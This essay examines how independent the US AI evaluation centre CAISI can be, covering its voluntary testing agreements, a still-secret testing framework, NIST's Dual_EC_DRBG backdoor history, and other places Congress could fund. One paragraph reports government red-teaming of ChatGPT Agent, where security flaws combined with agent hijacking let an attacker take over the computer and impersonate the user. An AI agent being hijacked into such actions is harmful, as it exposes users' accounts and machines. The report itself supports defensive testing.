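A law establishing CAISI would make it harder for an administration to close the centre, but it might not protect the people who run it. Federal law gives the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics a four-year term, but in August 2025 Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. The bureau continued to publish on a schedule it had announced in advance. A similar schedule might protect CAISI's work better than a fixed term for its director, because people would notice a missing report.

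### Testing by permission

CAISI can test an unreleased American model only if the developer allows it. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to such testing in August 2024, and in May 2026 the technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also give the government early access to models. NIST announced the 2024 agreements but did not publish their text, so its published work is the best evidence of what it may publish under them.

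In November and December 2024, the American and British institutes issued joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The agreements therefore allowed the institutes to publish at least some results about named models. The Sonnet report appeared about four weeks after the model's release and the o1 report about two weeks after, too late for buyers who wanted to see the results before adopting the models at release.

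Sometimes the company is the one that publicly reports what government researchers found in its product. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could take control of the computer and impersonate the customer on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and described them publicly that September.

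This was good for OpenAI's customers, and CAISI probably would not have found the flaws so early without OpenAI's cooperation. But if companies decide which cases to describe, the public will hear mostly about flaws the companies fixed quickly, and won't learn how often CAISI reported a problem and the developer released the model anyway.

CAISI needs nobody's permission to test a Chinese open-weight model, and its most detailed public evaluations are of such models. An American developer can punish CAISI for a harsh report by withholding its next model, but DeepSeek can't, because anyone can download its models. Someone who reads only CAISI's published reports could get a distorted picture of how Chinese and American models compare, even if every report is accurate.

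This can affect CAISI's decisions even if the developer threatens no one. Suppose CAISI expects to test four more models from a company over the next two years. If it publishes one embarrassing result, it could lose access to all four, so a conscientious director might withhold the result to keep finding and fixing flaws. The product would then be safer, but the public would have less evidence about how safe it was.

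H.R. 9363, which would write CAISI into law, would do little to change this, because CAISI could still withhold its evaluations. The mandatory tests that Hawley and Blumenthal propose would remove the threat that companies will withdraw. But they would also feel more like regulation, and companies might volunteer nothing beyond what the law required.

Some of the rules for testing are also secret. CAISI has a role in the administration's voluntary framework for testing frontier models before deployment. The White House finished the framework in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, two Democratic senators asked administration officials about the industry's influence on it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

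The government later refused to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, despite an agreement the two had reached in September after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Test questions about pathogens should stay secret, but it is much harder to see why the public can't know who receives the results or what happens if a model does badly.

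OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may value the tests, prefer one federal tester to many state regulators, or both.

### The committee's letter of 2023

In December 2023, six weeks after the Biden administration announced what became CAISI, leaders of the House Science Committee questioned the research it might fund. They wrote to NIST's director that AI safety findings often cited one another and had not been improved by outside experts' criticism. They also noted that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions. They wanted NIST to hold any grant recipients to the usual standards of federal science and to explain how it would choose them.

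*Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) lists the signers, who were three Republicans and three Democrats. Two of them, Lofgren and Obernolte, wanted in 2026 to authorize $100 million a year for CAISI. Legislators can evidently doubt the quality of a field and still want the government to spend more on it.

Part of the background was a possible partnership between NIST and the RAND Corporation, a research organization. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Coefficient Giving, already the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. NIST told the news site VentureBeat that it was considering a competitive process and had not made a decision. The worry was that one donor's view of AI risk could shape the government's research as well as the research the donor funded.

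The committee leaders had a point about quality, since later audits found that many safety benchmarks mostly measured general ability. But safety researchers carried out some of the most damaging audits, including one by Ren and colleagues, whose team included staff of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on extinction risk. This is some evidence that the field can correct its own mistakes, although the best-known audit came out only after the letter.

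A funder can also become dependent on a school of thought by appointing people from it. In 2024, when the Institute was expected to hire Paul Christiano, VentureBeat cited anonymous sources who said some NIST staff objected because of his links to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and takes extinction risk from AI seriously. NIST hired him that April. He was an obvious candidate on technical grounds, but the field is small, and many such candidates have worked for the same few organizations and taken money from the same donors.

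Excluding everyone with such ties would also exclude useful expertise. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), a study of grant reviews at the National Institutes of Health, found that reviewers favoured applicants whose research built on the reviewers' own. But those reviewers were also better at recognizing good proposals in those areas, and removing them would have slightly lowered the quality of the funded research. This supports using mixed panels for AI risk research, in which, for example, an alignment researcher and a security engineer both have to defend their scores.

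An administration can also impose a school of thought on a government research body, as the White House did when it told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework. A rule that kept one philanthropic donor from setting the agenda would not stop the president from setting it.

### How NIST lost trust in its cryptography

Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator that NIST approved in 2006, shows the risk of a standards agency relying too heavily on a more powerful partner. Encryption keys are random numbers, so anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys and read messages encrypted with them.

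The generator keeps a secret number *s* and uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve. At each step it multiplies *Q* by *s* and releases most of the digits of the result's first coordinate. It also multiplies *P* by *s* and uses the first coordinate of that result as the next *s*.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. From the output, this person can reconstruct *sQ* by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying it by *e* gives

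*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*

which reveals the next secret number and therefore everything the generator will produce. Finding *e* from the two points alone is practically impossible, but it is easy to pick *e* first and construct the points from it. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. The points had come from the National Security Agency (NSA), and nobody outside it could tell whether it knew *e*.

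NIST kept recommending the generator for another six years, until Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. The following April, NIST (2014) removed it from the draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm". NIST could do this without proving that the back door was deliberate, because a standard is of little use if people don't trust it.

FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reported that the direct damage was limited because many experts had avoided the generator from the start. But it did harm in at least one product, Juniper Networks' firewalls, where the company discovered unauthorized code in 2015. Researchers found that someone had replaced the value of *Q* in Juniper's version of the generator, so anyone who knew the matching *e* could decrypt customers' private traffic.

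Suspicion also spread to NIST standards with no known flaw. In its reply to its advisers, NIST (2015) acknowledged "legitimate questions" about the origin of its older recommended curves, although it knew of no attack on them when used correctly. It began reviewing them, but many software developers had already started switching to one designed by the academic Daniel Bernstein. In 2023, almost a decade after the scandal, NIST approved a signature method that uses Bernstein's curve.

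A panel of seven experts, including Vint Cerf of Google and the cryptographer Ron Rivest, examined what had gone wrong. They blamed a shortage of expertise within NIST and too much trust in the NSA, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014). NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology drew on their assessments in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), which recommended hiring more technical staff, documenting decisions openly and holding more public competitions. The committee wanted NIST to keep consulting the NSA but to know enough to reject its advice.

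Representative Alan Grayson proposed barring the use of defence money for consultation between the NSA and NIST. The digital rights group Access Now said this would make the two agencies effectively independent. The ban would have removed the NSA's pressure on NIST, but it would also have cut NIST off from some of the government's best cryptographers.

NIST adopted much of the committee's advice. It promised to disclose all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law clearly prevented it. It created an appeals process, though only for complaints that NIST had not followed its own procedures. It also planned to rewrite its agreement with the NSA and to put another $6 million into cryptography, more than half of what CAISI now gets for all its work.

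The reforms seem to have worked reasonably well. In 2016 NIST opened a competition for encryption that could resist quantum computers. One candidate, SIKE, reached the fourth round in 2022, when two Belgian researchers broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. Open review caught the flaw before SIKE became a standard. Yet NIST still faced questions about the bad generator it had approved sixteen years earlier. That same year Bernstein, who had helped design several entries, sued NIST for records about the NSA's role.

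CAISI is now in a similar position. Its staff is small, and it depends on the NSA and other agencies for knowledge about weapons and hacking, and on companies for access to models. The 2015 reforms suggest a rule requiring CAISI to publish each evaluation within, say, 90 days of the model's release, along with comments from any company or agency that saw the evaluation first. An official who wanted to withhold something for security reasons would have to sign a public notice saying so, so that Congress would at least know what had been withheld.

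### Other homes for the money

Congress could also give some of the money to other institutions. Each is independent of somebody, but none is independent of everybody:

| Institution | Access to AI systems | Keeping secrets | Speed | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University grants | Open-weight and public models | Poor, because academics need to publish | Years | Cancelled grants and fashions among reviewers |
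| National laboratories | Some company models, plus weapons data | Excellent | Months for existing teams | The Energy Department and its commercial partners |
| A NIST foundation | Whatever NIST or companies share | Depends on the project | Quick to hire and award money | Donors |
| Licensed private auditors | Internal records, if the law requires it | Good, under contract | Weeks or months | The developers that pay them |
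| Britain's AI Security Institute | Unreleased models, by agreement | Good | Weeks or months | British ministers and the companies |

University researchers have the most freedom to publish, and because many universities compete for grants, no single director can silence them all. But peer review protects them less than it used to. NSF cancelled more than 1,500 grants in the spring of 2025, including many on misinformation. That August, Trump ordered agencies to have political appointees review new awards and to treat peer reviewers' recommendations as advisory.

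Peer review doesn't guarantee a variety of views. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined areas of biology after leading scientists died early. Researchers who had never worked with the dead scientist published about 8% more in the area afterwards, and some of their papers became unusually influential. Powerful insiders had apparently been discouraging them. AI safety is a younger field with fewer senior people, so a few of them could have even more influence over who enters it.

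The national laboratories are best suited to work that should not be published. For example, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration and the laboratories on a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. Anthropic could not have built it safely alone, because it needed people with security clearances to identify which conversations were worrying. But the laboratories also want AI for their own research, which gives them a reason not to criticize the models they rely on. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to put its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

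A foundation could pay experts more than the civil service allows and raise money from donors. A bill introduced in 2024 would have created one to support NIST, similar to the foundation that raises private money for the National Institutes of Health (NIH). But donors may bias the research. In 2018 the NIH cancelled a $100 million trial of moderate drinking that alcohol companies were mostly funding through its foundation. An internal review found that staff had sought the companies' support and that early contacts seemed to have biased the study towards showing a benefit. AI companies would be the obvious donors to a NIST foundation, so Congress would have to keep them from influencing the choice of studies as well as the results.

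Private auditors could get deeper access than any of these if a law such as the FRONTIER Act required developers to open their records. Their weakness is that the developers they audit also pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

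The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something similar for AI: an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators. CAISI and the British institute already test models, so the paper overstates the problem when it says that safety claims depend entirely on companies and the assessors they select, but no law requires those tests. A clearinghouse seems a promising use of public money, though AI audits are harder to check than those in the Indian experiment, where a second inspector could take a reading from the same chimney to see whether the first had lied. Two honest auditors may disagree about an AI model's risk because nobody has settled how to measure it.

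Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest to what CAISI's supporters want. It has reported funding of £66 million a year. It tests unreleased models, employs many more researchers than CAISI and awards grants to outsiders. Yet it is part of a government department, and no statute establishes it. In February 2025 a minister changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services.

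The institute also depends on companies to give it access voluntarily, and it has been careful with their reputations. Its first test results, published in May 2024, identified the five models only by colours, such as Red and Purple. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of its grant programme for alignment research. Although its budget is eight times the size of CAISI's, the institute is not independent of either ministers or companies.

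American legislators have no say over what the British institute studies, and its staff do not have automatic access to American secrets. But a White House official cannot order it to stop publishing. When the American and British institutes test the same model, as they did in 2024, suppressing a bad result would require both governments to cooperate.
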